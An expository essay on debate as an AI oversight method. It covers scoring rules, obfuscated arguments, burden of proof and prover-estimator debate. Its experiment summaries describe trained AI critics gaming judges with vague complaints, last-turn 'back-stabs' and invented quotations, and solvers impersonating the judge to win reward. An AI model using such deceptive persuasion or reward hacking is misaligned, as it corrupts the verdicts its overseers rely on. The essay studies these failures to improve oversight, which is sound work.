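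A reader pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should issue a challenge, even if a wrong guess meant losing. The reader concluded that a spurious challenge should have only a tiny chance of success. Someone replied with a version in which the challenger asks a yes-or-no question and wins if the opponent and the opponent's partner answer differently. But this person noticed that the challenger could ask a question so hard that two honest partners would disagree and lose, which is much the same as losing because their argument was too complex.

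### Rewarding a debater who concedes

If one debater's gain is the other's loss, a debater who realizes that the opponent is right has no reason to say so. Elasky made this point about protocols in which one AI proposes an answer and another criticizes it: conceding makes no sense for the critic unless it earns something. In one version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic was still scored on how often the judge rejected them. If it obeyed and the judge agreed, it got nothing. (In training, the critic learned to ignore the instruction.)

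In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed a scoring system that makes conceding worthwhile. The judge assesses each contribution as soon as a debater makes it, assuming nobody will refute it later. A contribution that appears to defeat the previous argument earns 1 point, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, scores 0. Points accumulate, so a debater who has told one lie has no extra reason to defend it.

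In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may soon move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes. Both finish on −1, so the second AI would have done better to concede at the start.

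The 2-point penalty is meant to discourage bluffing. Suppose a dishonest objection convinces the judge and the opponent then refutes it with probability *r*. With a 1-point penalty, the objector's expected score is 1 − *r*, which is never negative, so bluffing can't do worse than conceding. With a 2-point penalty, the expected score is 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if the opponent refutes more than half of such objections.

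The proposal assumes that every bad argument, including a bad objection, has a defeater, which is an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. Demski believes this because it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain. But as Rohin Shah noted in the comments, the debaters also have to be able to find the defeater. An obfuscated argument's defeater is its wrong step, which neither debater can find.

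The complexity objection is a hard case for this scoring. If a correct argument has 1,000 steps, the honest debater may have no short answer to the claim that one of them is probably wrong. If the honest debater refutes that claim 10% of the time, a dishonest debater who raises it and convinces the judge can expect 0.8 points, compared with 0 for conceding.

The penalty can also discourage honest debaters from exposing lies. A debater who exposes a lie loses 2 points if the liar gives a convincing but false reply. Demski worked out that exposing the lie is worthwhile only if the honest refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as the dishonest reply. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the honest debater can expect 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points and does better to concede. Shah raised this problem in the comments, and Demski agreed that it was "really bad".

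Shah also argued that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty in the worst case. If every argument, true or false, has some reply that would convince the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this and added a note conceding that the post gave little reason to prefer this scoring to the usual kind, in which one side wins what the other loses. Demski still hoped that honest replies would be easier to find than dishonest ones, so that training might lead to honest play.

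Vojtech Kovarik, whom Demski quotes, argued for keeping the two sides fully opposed. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's argument that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If confusion means a draw, the debater will mention the flaw. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater will keep quiet. A rule that punishes both debaters when a debate gets too complicated would therefore protect a false argument whose flaw is hard to explain.

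### What the objector has to supply

A useful test for any of these remedies is whether it requires something that only an honest objector can supply. A bare assertion of complexity fails the test because anyone can make one. Requiring the objector to give up points also fails, because honest and dishonest objectors both have points to give up.

Requiring objectors to name a wrong step passes the test when the honest objector knows where the error is. Barnes described a similar rule to Filan, in which the judge rejects an AI's plan if another AI can substantiate a criticism of it, and accepts the plan if the critic cannot and the plan otherwise looks good. A dishonest critic of a correct argument has no wrong step to name, and if they invent one, the judge can examine that step alone. But an honest critic of an obfuscated argument cannot name one either, so the rule protects true arguments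 but also accepts obfuscated ones.

An honest critic may be able to offer other evidence, such as a short independent proof that the conclusion is false. The primality test in the RSA-2048 example is such a proof, and a dishonest critic of a true claim cannot produce one. But the judge then has to weigh one argument against another. Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid this even in the debate about the water pipes, because they expected judges in unfamiliar fields to be better at settling one very small claim than at comparing the overall strength of two large arguments.

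The rules could also require the critic to show by calculation that a few errors would overturn the conclusion. A dishonest critic cannot show this for a stable argument, which survives errors in a few of its subclaims, but can show it for a true argument that is sensitive, meaning that one or very few errors would overturn it.

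## Do AI critics trained to win attack correct answers this way?

In at least one experiment, from July 2026, an AI critic trained in debates about competition mathematics learned to tell the judge that correct solutions were incomplete or fell short of a full proof. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both the proposer and the critic. The proposer solved problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions, and the critic attacked the solutions. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the solutions. In the short format, the critic spoke once and the judge decided. The longer format added a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

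In the longer format, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the examples the team quoted, it said that the solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof" but named no wrong step. This is close to a complexity objection, since a critic can say it about almost any solution. It may also be true, because a competition solution can reach the right answer without proving every step.

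The critic also learned a trick that the team called a "back-stab". It first told the judge that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final statement, which the proposer could not answer.

The team repeated the experiment with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model that was debating. At the start of training, this judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly. It also came to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller.

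The team blamed the problem on rules that rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, even if it was correct, and that always let the critic speak last. They suggested either penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Vague critiques are hard to prove spurious, however. Simultaneous statements would stop the back-stab, but the critic could still complain earlier in the debate that the solution was incomplete.

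Each version was run only once, with a single random seed, so another run could have gone differently. The team had also worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for a version without a critic. This weakens their comparison of the two, but it probably does not explain the spurious critiques, which appeared with both judges. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems before training, which they think is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

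### Why the solutions still improved

The proposer's accuracy kept rising while the judge rejected more of its correct solutions. This is possible because training compared eight attempts at each question and credited each with the difference between its score and the group's average. If the judge becomes harsher on all eight, the average falls, but the better attempts can still score above it.

Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still scores 0.25 points more than a wrong one on average. Training therefore still favours correct solutions, though more weakly. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, makes the same general point that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming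 more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts remain informative on average.

How much false rejection matters therefore depends on what the verdicts are for. A developer who uses them only for training may be able to accept a judge that rejects 70% of correct proofs, but a company that uses them to decide which security proofs to trust cannot. Kenton and colleagues take the developer's view in their blog post. They plan to keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. They also compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, which implies that a critic can lie and still do its job.

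This works only if the critic's attacks don't make the judge accept correct solutions less often than wrong ones. Suppose that, after hearing complaints about complexity, the judge accepts 10% of long, correct solutions and 20% of short, wrong ones. Training would then push the proposer toward the short, wrong solutions. This problem was unlikely to appear in the MATH experiment because the debaters could write only a few hundred words at a time.

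### A judge that mostly held out

The judge behaved better in Kenton and colleagues' own training experiment, which capped the length of critiques. They trained a model roughly in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself.

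Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or an approving critic in about 90% of its solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than preventing the collapse in accuracy.

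The critic in this experiment also learned to attack whatever it saw. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Sometimes it pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims the solver had not justified, and this convinced the judge. At other times it quibbled over the wording of the question, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and these quibbles won the critic an occasional vote but seldom a majority.

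In one transcript, the critic's bluff fails. The question gives three expressions containing *x* and asks which values of *x* make them consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The solver correctly answers 64 and 1/4. It uses the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the outer two, and deals separately with the case where the first term is zero. The critic calls this contradictory and says the solver has not ruled out other answers. The judge checks the special case, finds that the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3, and agrees with the solver that they do not form a geometric sequence. The judge could do this because the critic had pointed to a particular step in a solution short enough to check.

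We would need the judge's two error rates separately to see how often it wrongly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues score the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error. It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the judge guesses at random. The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one. But suppose there are 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions. A judge who rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones scores 0.61, and so does a judge who rejects 30% of the correct ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The coefficient could therefore stay stable while the judge's errors shifted from false acceptance to false rejection.

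The judge did much worse when the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. The solver spoke last in this version, whereas the critic did in the MATH experiment. This fits the MATH team's view that speaking last is an advantage, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

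A further test suggests that making the critic honest would not be enough. The researchers froze the solver and trained the critic using the known answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to persuasion.

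### Critics that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. The researchers did not train the debaters. A proposer answered a question, and the critic could agree or disagree, so the setup gave it no reason to attack an answer it had assessed as correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. For comparison, the researchers had the proposer defend its answer to the judge without a critic.

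The table shows each error as a share of all the answers judged.

| Debater and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted, no critic | Wrong answers accepted, with critic | Correct answers rejected, no critic | Correct answers rejected, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
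| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.5% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.3% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

Adding a critic did not increase false rejection in any of the five pairings, and in the first three it also substantially reduced false acceptance. This is the opposite of what happened in the MATH experiment, most likely because these critics gained nothing from disagreeing. The critic in the weakest pairing still objected to about 16% of the correct answers it saw, compared with 3% or fewer in the two puzzle pairings.

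One of these objections concerned a correct program that passed all ten of its tests. The critic traced the program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A judge can expose an objection like this, but only if it steps through the program.

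### When judges check and when they trust

Elasky and colleagues had another AI model review a sample of the transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own checking, for instance by tracing the code or building a test case. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed from full debates. In the other two, the rate fell when a critic was present, from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. These two judges tended to summarize what the critic said.

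A judge that doesn't check can also dismiss a correct criticism. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was 0. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The high rates of checking in the stronger pairings cover only verdicts that turned out to be right, so they are less reassuring than they look. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debates in which the critic was right with debates in which it was wrong. Recall, one measure of how reliably a judge reaches the right verdict, was 0.88 for the Qwen3.5-35B judge when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, it fell from 0.90 to 0.56. The critic was probably wrong more often on harder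 questions, which would account for some of the drop. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping" much of the time. A judge like this does well when the critic is honest and capable, but a dishonest critic would have many chances to mislead it.

Telling the judge to be careful did not reliably help either. Under the original instructions, the judge had to do its own check, treat the proposer's defence as biased, call a program wrong only if it could give a specific input on which the program fails, and lean toward accepting the program when in doubt. In some debates where both debaters rightly considered a program correct, the judge still invented a failing input and overruled them. In one case it described how the program would corrupt the last item in a list, although the program contained a check to prevent that.

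When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, rose from 0.69 to 0.77 without a critic but only from 0.83 to 0.85 with one. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. The researchers removed all the instructions together, so we can't tell which one had lowered the Qwen judge's score. But the invented inputs show that requiring a specific failure protects correct answers only if somebody checks that the failure is real.

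### Choosing the most persuasive critique

Arcadia Alignment imitated training with best-of-*N*, a method that takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers simulated a better-trained proposer by favouring the solutions that the judge scored highest, and a better-trained critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the score most. They instructed the critic to argue that the solution was wrong and forbade it to concede.

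Across 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Selecting the most persuasive of 50 critiques made almost no further difference. The researchers measured the accuracy of the chosen solutions, not how often the judge turned against correct ones. Selecting critiques is also much weaker than training, in which a critic can discover a trick that works on every question.

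Two of their examples show how a judge responds to an objection, depending on whether it identifies a specific failure. In the first, a program used a simple formula for the expected number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The formula was wrong. One critic tried several small cases, believed the formula matched all of them, and argued that so simple a formula could not be right in general. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic looked at a centre joined to two outer points, where the formula gives 6 moves, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

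The right answer in that case is 5, because the first move reaches one of the outer points, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other outer point from there takes three more moves on average. The second critic had therefore found a real failure through a faulty calculation. The judge in these experiments answered in a single word, without reasoning first, so it may well have been responding to the look of a worked example.

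In the second example, the program was also wrong, and the critic suspected its search method. The search worked in the cases the critic tried, but the critic ended by saying that it could still fail in a case with more steps, without giving one. On this question, selecting more persuasive critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. Although the program was wrong, the critic had no more evidence to show the judge than the critics in the MATH experiment had when they called correct solutions incomplete.

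### A trained version of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models for prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's subclaims. The models did not learn to play well enough for the experiment to show whether true complex arguments survive this protocol.

The questions were about the content of long passages. Most of the experiments used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, which is very small by current standards, and larger models checked the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover hardly changed during training and seldom earned a positive reward. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were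 meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because incentives that work in theory may not give a model a signal it can learn from. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The models struggled to split a claim sensibly, and Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also say their results do not refute the theory. They did not build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the experiment provides no error rates for true and false complex arguments.

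### The missing test

None of these experiments let the critic raise a complexity objection as a formal move with its own effect on the verdict, and as of December 2026 no other published experiment appears to have done so. Kenton and colleagues came closest by instructing critics to direct the judge to the part of a solution most worth checking. After training, these critics behaved the same way as critics told to confirm correct solutions, so the instruction seems to have made little difference.

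The experiments also used arguments that the judge could read in full. When an answer was wrong, a capable critic could usually have found a specific mistake or a failing test, which isn't the case with an obfuscated argument. So although the MATH experiment shows that a trained critic will use vague complaints against correct answers if they sway the judge, it doesn't show how well a judge could distinguish those complaints from an honest critic's doubts about an obfuscated argument.

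A direct test would need true and obfuscated arguments of similar length and form. The researchers would need to know which is which, without the debaters knowing where the flaws are. One way to build such arguments is from factoring problems, by multiplying two large primes and giving the debaters only the product, as in the RSA-2048 example. The researchers then know which claims about the factors are false, while the debaters can only guess. The researchers could run the same debates with and without a complexity objection and count false acceptances and false rejections separately. This would show how many true arguments the rule blocks for each false one.

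## Does placing the burden of proof on one side remove the symmetry?

A judge who cannot tell a true complex argument from an obfuscated one still has to decide. One option is to give a default verdict whenever the debate does not settle the question, which puts the burden of proof on one side.

The judge can accept any argument that nobody has refuted, or reject any argument that nobody has fully verified. In the 1,000-step example, where the judge checks 20 steps, the first rule accepts 98% of the false arguments and the second rejects every true one. The burden of proof therefore determines which error the judge makes, but it does not separate true arguments from false ones.

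A default may still be reasonable if the judge has good reason to think, before the debate starts, that the claim is probably true or probably false. This starting probability is the judge's prior.

### How little 20 correct steps add

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a judge who sees new evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

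Twenty correct steps are certain if the argument is true and 98% likely if it is false, so

new odds = old odds × 1/0.98 ≈ old odds × 1.02.

A judge who starts at 50% has odds of 1, which rise to about 1.02, or a probability of 50.5%. A judge who starts at 10% ends at 10.2%. To go from 50% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 9, a judge would have to check 889 of the 1,000 steps and find them all correct.

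### How sure the judge should be

How confident the judge should be before accepting depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a false claim and *R* the cost of rejecting a true one. If the claim is true with probability *p*, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average and rejecting it costs *pR*. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If approving an insecure program is as bad as rejecting a secure one, the judge should approve any program that is more than 50% likely to be secure. If it is nine times as bad, the judge should approve only programs that are more than 90% likely to be secure.

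| Prior | After 20 correct steps | Verdict if the errors cost the same | Verdict if false acceptance costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | Reject | Reject |
| 50% | 50.5% | Accept | Reject |
| 80% | 80.3% | Accept | Reject |
| 95% | 95.1% | Accept | Accept |

The judge would have reached all but one of these verdicts without checking anything. The exception is the case where the prior is 50% and the two possible errors are equally bad, because the judge would have had no reason to prefer either verdict. When the threshold is 90%, finding the 20 steps correct changes the verdict only if the prior is between about 89.8% and 90%.

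Suppose the judge hears 1,000 arguments of this kind, 800 of them true. Rejecting a true argument counts as a loss of 1 unit, and accepting a false one counts as a loss of 9. Rejecting them all gives a total loss of 800 units. Accepting every argument in which no error turned up would let through about 196 false ones, for a total loss of 1,764. Rejecting everything gives the smaller loss, but the judge rejects 800 true arguments to stop 200 false ones.

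Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study how to choose verdict rules more generally. Their judge knows which scenarios are possible, how likely each one is, and which moves each debater could make in it. Before the debate, the judge announces a rule that sets each debater's chance of winning for every pair of moves. Heckett and Conitzer measure a rule's error by the value the judge can expect to lose because the wrong debater sometimes wins.

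Suppose that both debaters have exactly the same moves whether the claim is true or false. It follows from these definitions that, under any rule, the claim's defender has the same chance of winning, *w*, in both cases. The expected loss is then

*pR*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*Aw*.

The loss is linear in *w*, so it is lowest when *w* is 0 or 1. The judge does best by always rejecting or always accepting, depending on whether *p* is above the threshold. So when the debate carries no information, a default is the best rule, but its verdicts are only as good as the prior.

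A judge can do much better when the truth limits what the debaters can do. In Heckett and Conitzer's main example, two economists disagree about whether minimum wage increases have gone with higher or lower productivity. One can cite 32 past increases and the other only 8, but the politician judging them does not know which economist can cite more. The politician asks each for four examples and checks them all. Both economists can supply four, so this test alone does not settle the question.

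One of Heckett and Conitzer's methods is to announce a random ranking of all possible moves and favour whoever makes the higher-ranked one. Here a move is a set of four examples. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the economist with 8 can form only 70, so the better-supported economist holds the top-ranked set about 99.8% of the time. The politician started with a 50% prior and still almost always picks the right side. The method works because an economist who submits a bad example loses immediately. A debater can make a complexity objection whether the opponent's argument is true or false, so no ranking of moves would help the judge assess that objection.

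### Priors that carry outside evidence

A prior helps when evidence from outside the debate makes it differ between true and false claims. Suppose a company's records show that 95% of the programs from a team with strict testing are secure, compared with 20% from another team. Each team submits 500 programs with long security arguments. A judge with a 90% threshold accepts the first team's programs unless a check finds an error, and rejects all of the other team's.

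The judge then rejects 100 of the 575 secure programs, or 17%, and accepts about 24.5 of the 425 insecure ones, or 6%. The two error rates add up to 23%, compared with 98% for the checks alone.

However, the records stay useful only if dishonest debaters cannot change which claims reach the judge. If they learn the judge's policy and pass another 200 flawed programs through the trusted team, only 475 of the team's 700 programs will be secure. That is 68%, well below the threshold, but a judge relying on the old records will keep accepting the team's programs.

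Debaters can also choose which claims to dispute. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true. Honest opponents dispute all 100 false claims, and dishonest opponents dispute 100 true ones. Half of the disputed claims are then true, so the prior for a disputed claim should be 50%, not 90%. If the dishonest opponents dispute only 10 true claims, about 9% of the disputed claims are true. A judge who learns this rate from experience will reject every disputed claim, so the dishonest opponents can defeat whichever 10 true claims they most want to suppress.

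Priors about individual subclaims are even easier to get around, because in Barnes and Christiano's recipe the dishonest debater already picks subclaims that sound honest.

Debaters have less freedom during training if the developer chooses the questions. In the setting that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, each question comes from a fixed distribution, so the debaters cannot change the mix of questions, but they still choose their answers. If the right answer is yes for 95% of the questions and the judge relies on that rate, a debater will usually lose when falsely answering no and usually win when falsely answering yes.

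A judge who relies on a prior can also look more discerning than they are. Elasky and colleagues found that the format of a debate changes a judge's leanings. For example, a judge who hears only the proposer may become more inclined to agree. They reported macro-F1 because raw accuracy can hide whether a judge errs toward accepting or rejecting. If 80% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time, and so is a judge who makes the right call on 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The first judge's macro-F1 is 0.44 and the second's is 0.74.

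### Defaults tied to an answer

The simplest default is a fixed answer, such as "no" unless someone proves "yes". Under this rule, after an inconclusive debate, the judge treats a piece of code as unsafe if the question was "Is this code safe?" but as safe if the question was "Does this code have a flaw?" Whoever words the question therefore chooses the default. In a recursive debate, the debaters word the subclaims, so a dishonest debater can word each one to get the default they want.

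The problem can arise without dishonesty. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the developer trains a model to check research papers written by an AI agent. The suggested questions include whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative. A default answer of "no" would favour the paper on the first question and count against it on the second.

A developer can avoid this by setting a default action, such as withholding the code unless someone shows that it is safe. This works when one action is clearly more cautious than the other, but not for a question like which of two experiments to run next, where neither answer is more cautious.

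### Defaults tied to a role

Another option is to put the burden on whoever makes the claim, whichever answer they choose. Prover-estimator debate does this by letting the prover argue for either yes or no. Rewording the question then makes no difference, because a prover who says "yes, the code is safe" has to defend the same claim as one who says "no, the code has no flaw".

This solves the negation problem, but only some true answers can meet the burden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their guarantee to questions whose correct answer, yes or no, has a checkable proof. An honest prover will lose if no such proof exists, which may happen when the right answer is that a program has no flaw.

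A prover's failure also doesn't show that the opposite answer is true. If the prover can't establish that the code is safe, the judge hasn't learned that it has a flaw, and the company still has to decide whether to release it. The symmetry objection also still applies, because meeting the burden is as hard with a true 1,000-step argument as with an obfuscated one.

In competitive debate, the side with the burden of proof also gets an advantage. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, the affirmative team in American policy debate must prove its proposition but speaks last, and neither team may raise new arguments in the closing speeches. In the MATH experiment, the critic spoke last. Giving the proposer the last word would let it answer a late accusation about a particular step. It would help less against a complexity objection, because one more speech cannot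 defend 1,000 steps. Elasky, commenting on the post, doubted that researchers could learn much more from human formats. Human debaters have to present their whole case in their opening speeches, whereas researchers want AI debate to handle arguments too large to write out.

### A third verdict

When a debate is inconclusive, neither accepting nor rejecting the claim seems right, so the judge could declare the debate unresolved. This is more candid, but a debater who expects to lose could then aim for that verdict instead.

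Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and an unresolved debate scores 0.5 for each side. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument would otherwise score about 0, so they gain about half a point if they confuse the judge enough to leave the debate unresolved. Any score above 0 for an unresolved debate gives them a reason to do this. A score of 0 removes that reason, but then an honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument also gains nothing by leaving the debate unresolved.

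Barnes told Filan that the OpenAI team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a system whose debates always end in draws is unusable. The team's recursion payments discourage debaters from forcing a draw by steering the debate to a pointless question, but they do not prevent a draw when nobody can find a flaw in the argument or show that it has none.

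*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, a 2026 paper, describes a system in which a language model scores each challenge and each rebuttal for logic and ethics. One side wins only if its combined score leads by a set margin, and otherwise the exchange is unresolved. If the margin is 0.2 and the defender scores 0.8, a challenger who scores 0.5 loses, but one who scores 0.65 gets an unresolved verdict. A challenger with no real objection can therefore avoid losing by looking nearly as convincing as the defender.

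The incentive is easier to see in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). One model, the benchmarker, sets a question and another model answers it. The benchmarker can accept the answer or object that it is incorrect or obscure. A panel of other models votes on the objection, and people decide if the panel is split. If they cannot decide, the episode is dropped and counts for neither side.

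For a benchmarker facing a correct answer, the possible results are:

| What the benchmarker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | The answerer wins |
| Objects, and the judges reject the objection | The answerer wins |
| Objects, and the human judges cannot resolve it | Nobody wins |
| Objects, and the judges uphold the objection | The benchmarker wins |

Under these rules, objecting never turns out worse than accepting. Objecting that an answer is obscure is close to making a complexity objection that formally affects the outcome, although here it is used to benchmark models, not to train debaters. The answerer has a similar incentive to call a question ill-posed, because a model that cannot answer loses, but the judges drop the episode if they agree with that objection.

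Dropped episodes can also distort the results. Suppose a model would win 60 episodes out of 100 but gets 30 of its 40 losses dropped. It then wins 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, without giving any more correct answers.

### Where rejecting by default is tolerable

Rejecting by default makes most sense when a false acceptance could do serious harm and a false rejection only wastes some work. The safety-case sketch describes a setting meant to be like this, in which an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. Then the developers reset the datacentre. They use the paper only if it passes every one of several debates.

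The safety argument depends on soundness. Debate training has to keep the agent's errors below a small fraction of its actions, and serious sabotage has to require more bad actions than the agent could take in one run. For example, if sabotage takes 20 bad actions and 1% of the agent's 200 actions are bad, the expected number of bad actions is 2, which is far too few. The argument cautiously assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. But if obfuscated arguments reliably win, the developer can no longer assume that errors are rare.

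Repeating the debate doesn't make up for this. Suppose a paper rests on 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and each debate checks a fresh random set of 20. The paper passes ten debates in a row 82% of the time. To bring this down to 10%, the developer would need 114 debates with a total of 2,280 checks, more than twice the number of steps in the paper. If judges sometimes make mistakes, repetition also makes them more likely to reject sound work. A correct paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has a 60% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent.

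Completeness matters less for safety. The protocol in the sketch gives no answer when small errors in the subclaims could change the conclusion, which withholds some true answers but doesn't put false ones into use. According to the sketch, the protocol would not be very useful if it gave no answer to a large share of the questions that matter. Barnes and Christiano expected such cases to be common, because they believed many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify.

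Whether to refuse these answers depends on how much more harm a wrong answer does than the loss of a correct one. Suppose 300 papers rest on arguments of this kind and 270 are right. Refusing them all loses 270 correct papers and stops 30 wrong ones. If a wrong paper does nine times as much harm as the loss of a correct one, refusing and accepting are equally harmful. If it does 1,000 times as much, the developer should refuse any paper that is less than 99.9% likely to be right.

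A rejected paper can also be valuable. The sketch proposes using such agents for alignment research, which developers may need before they build systems too dangerous for this kind of safety argument to cover. Rejecting a correct but complex result could delay that research or leave developers relying on a worse method.

Refusing advice can also be risky. Suppose an AI system warns, correctly, that a new model will sabotage its users, and the only argument for this is long and easy to overturn. If the developers reject the warning by default, they release the model. To be cautious, they would have to put the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. A dishonest debater could then block the release of a safe model with a long, false warning that nobody can refute.

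## How does prover-estimator debate handle flaws that nobody can locate?

A debater who is sure that an argument contains an error, but cannot find it, has useful information. Most of the rules considered so far give the debater no good way to express it, because they either require the debater to identify a wrong step or allow an objection that doesn't say where the error is. Another option is to have the debater state the probability that each step is right, and to score those probabilities.

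### Scoring doubt

Barnes and Christiano had already added such scores to their rules in 2020. In their example, an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training debaters to win would teach them to overstate their confidence.

They therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best average score when they state the probabilities they believe. Their rule compares the logarithms of the two debaters' probabilities. When the claim is true, the overconfident debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. When it is false, they lose ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Since the claim is false 2% of the time, the overconfident debater loses about 0.09 per claim on average.

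Barnes and Christiano also let debaters make one estimate depend on another. Suppose an honest debater knows that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which one is false. The debater can show that the argument fails, without locating the flaw, by giving A a 50% chance of being true and B a 0% chance if A is true. Separate estimates of 50% for each claim would suggest a 25% chance that both are true.

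Unfortunately, anyone can produce such estimates. A reader noticed that in one of the physics problems, the honest debater gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and so doubted every part equally. A dishonest debater can spread doubt over a correct argument in the same way.

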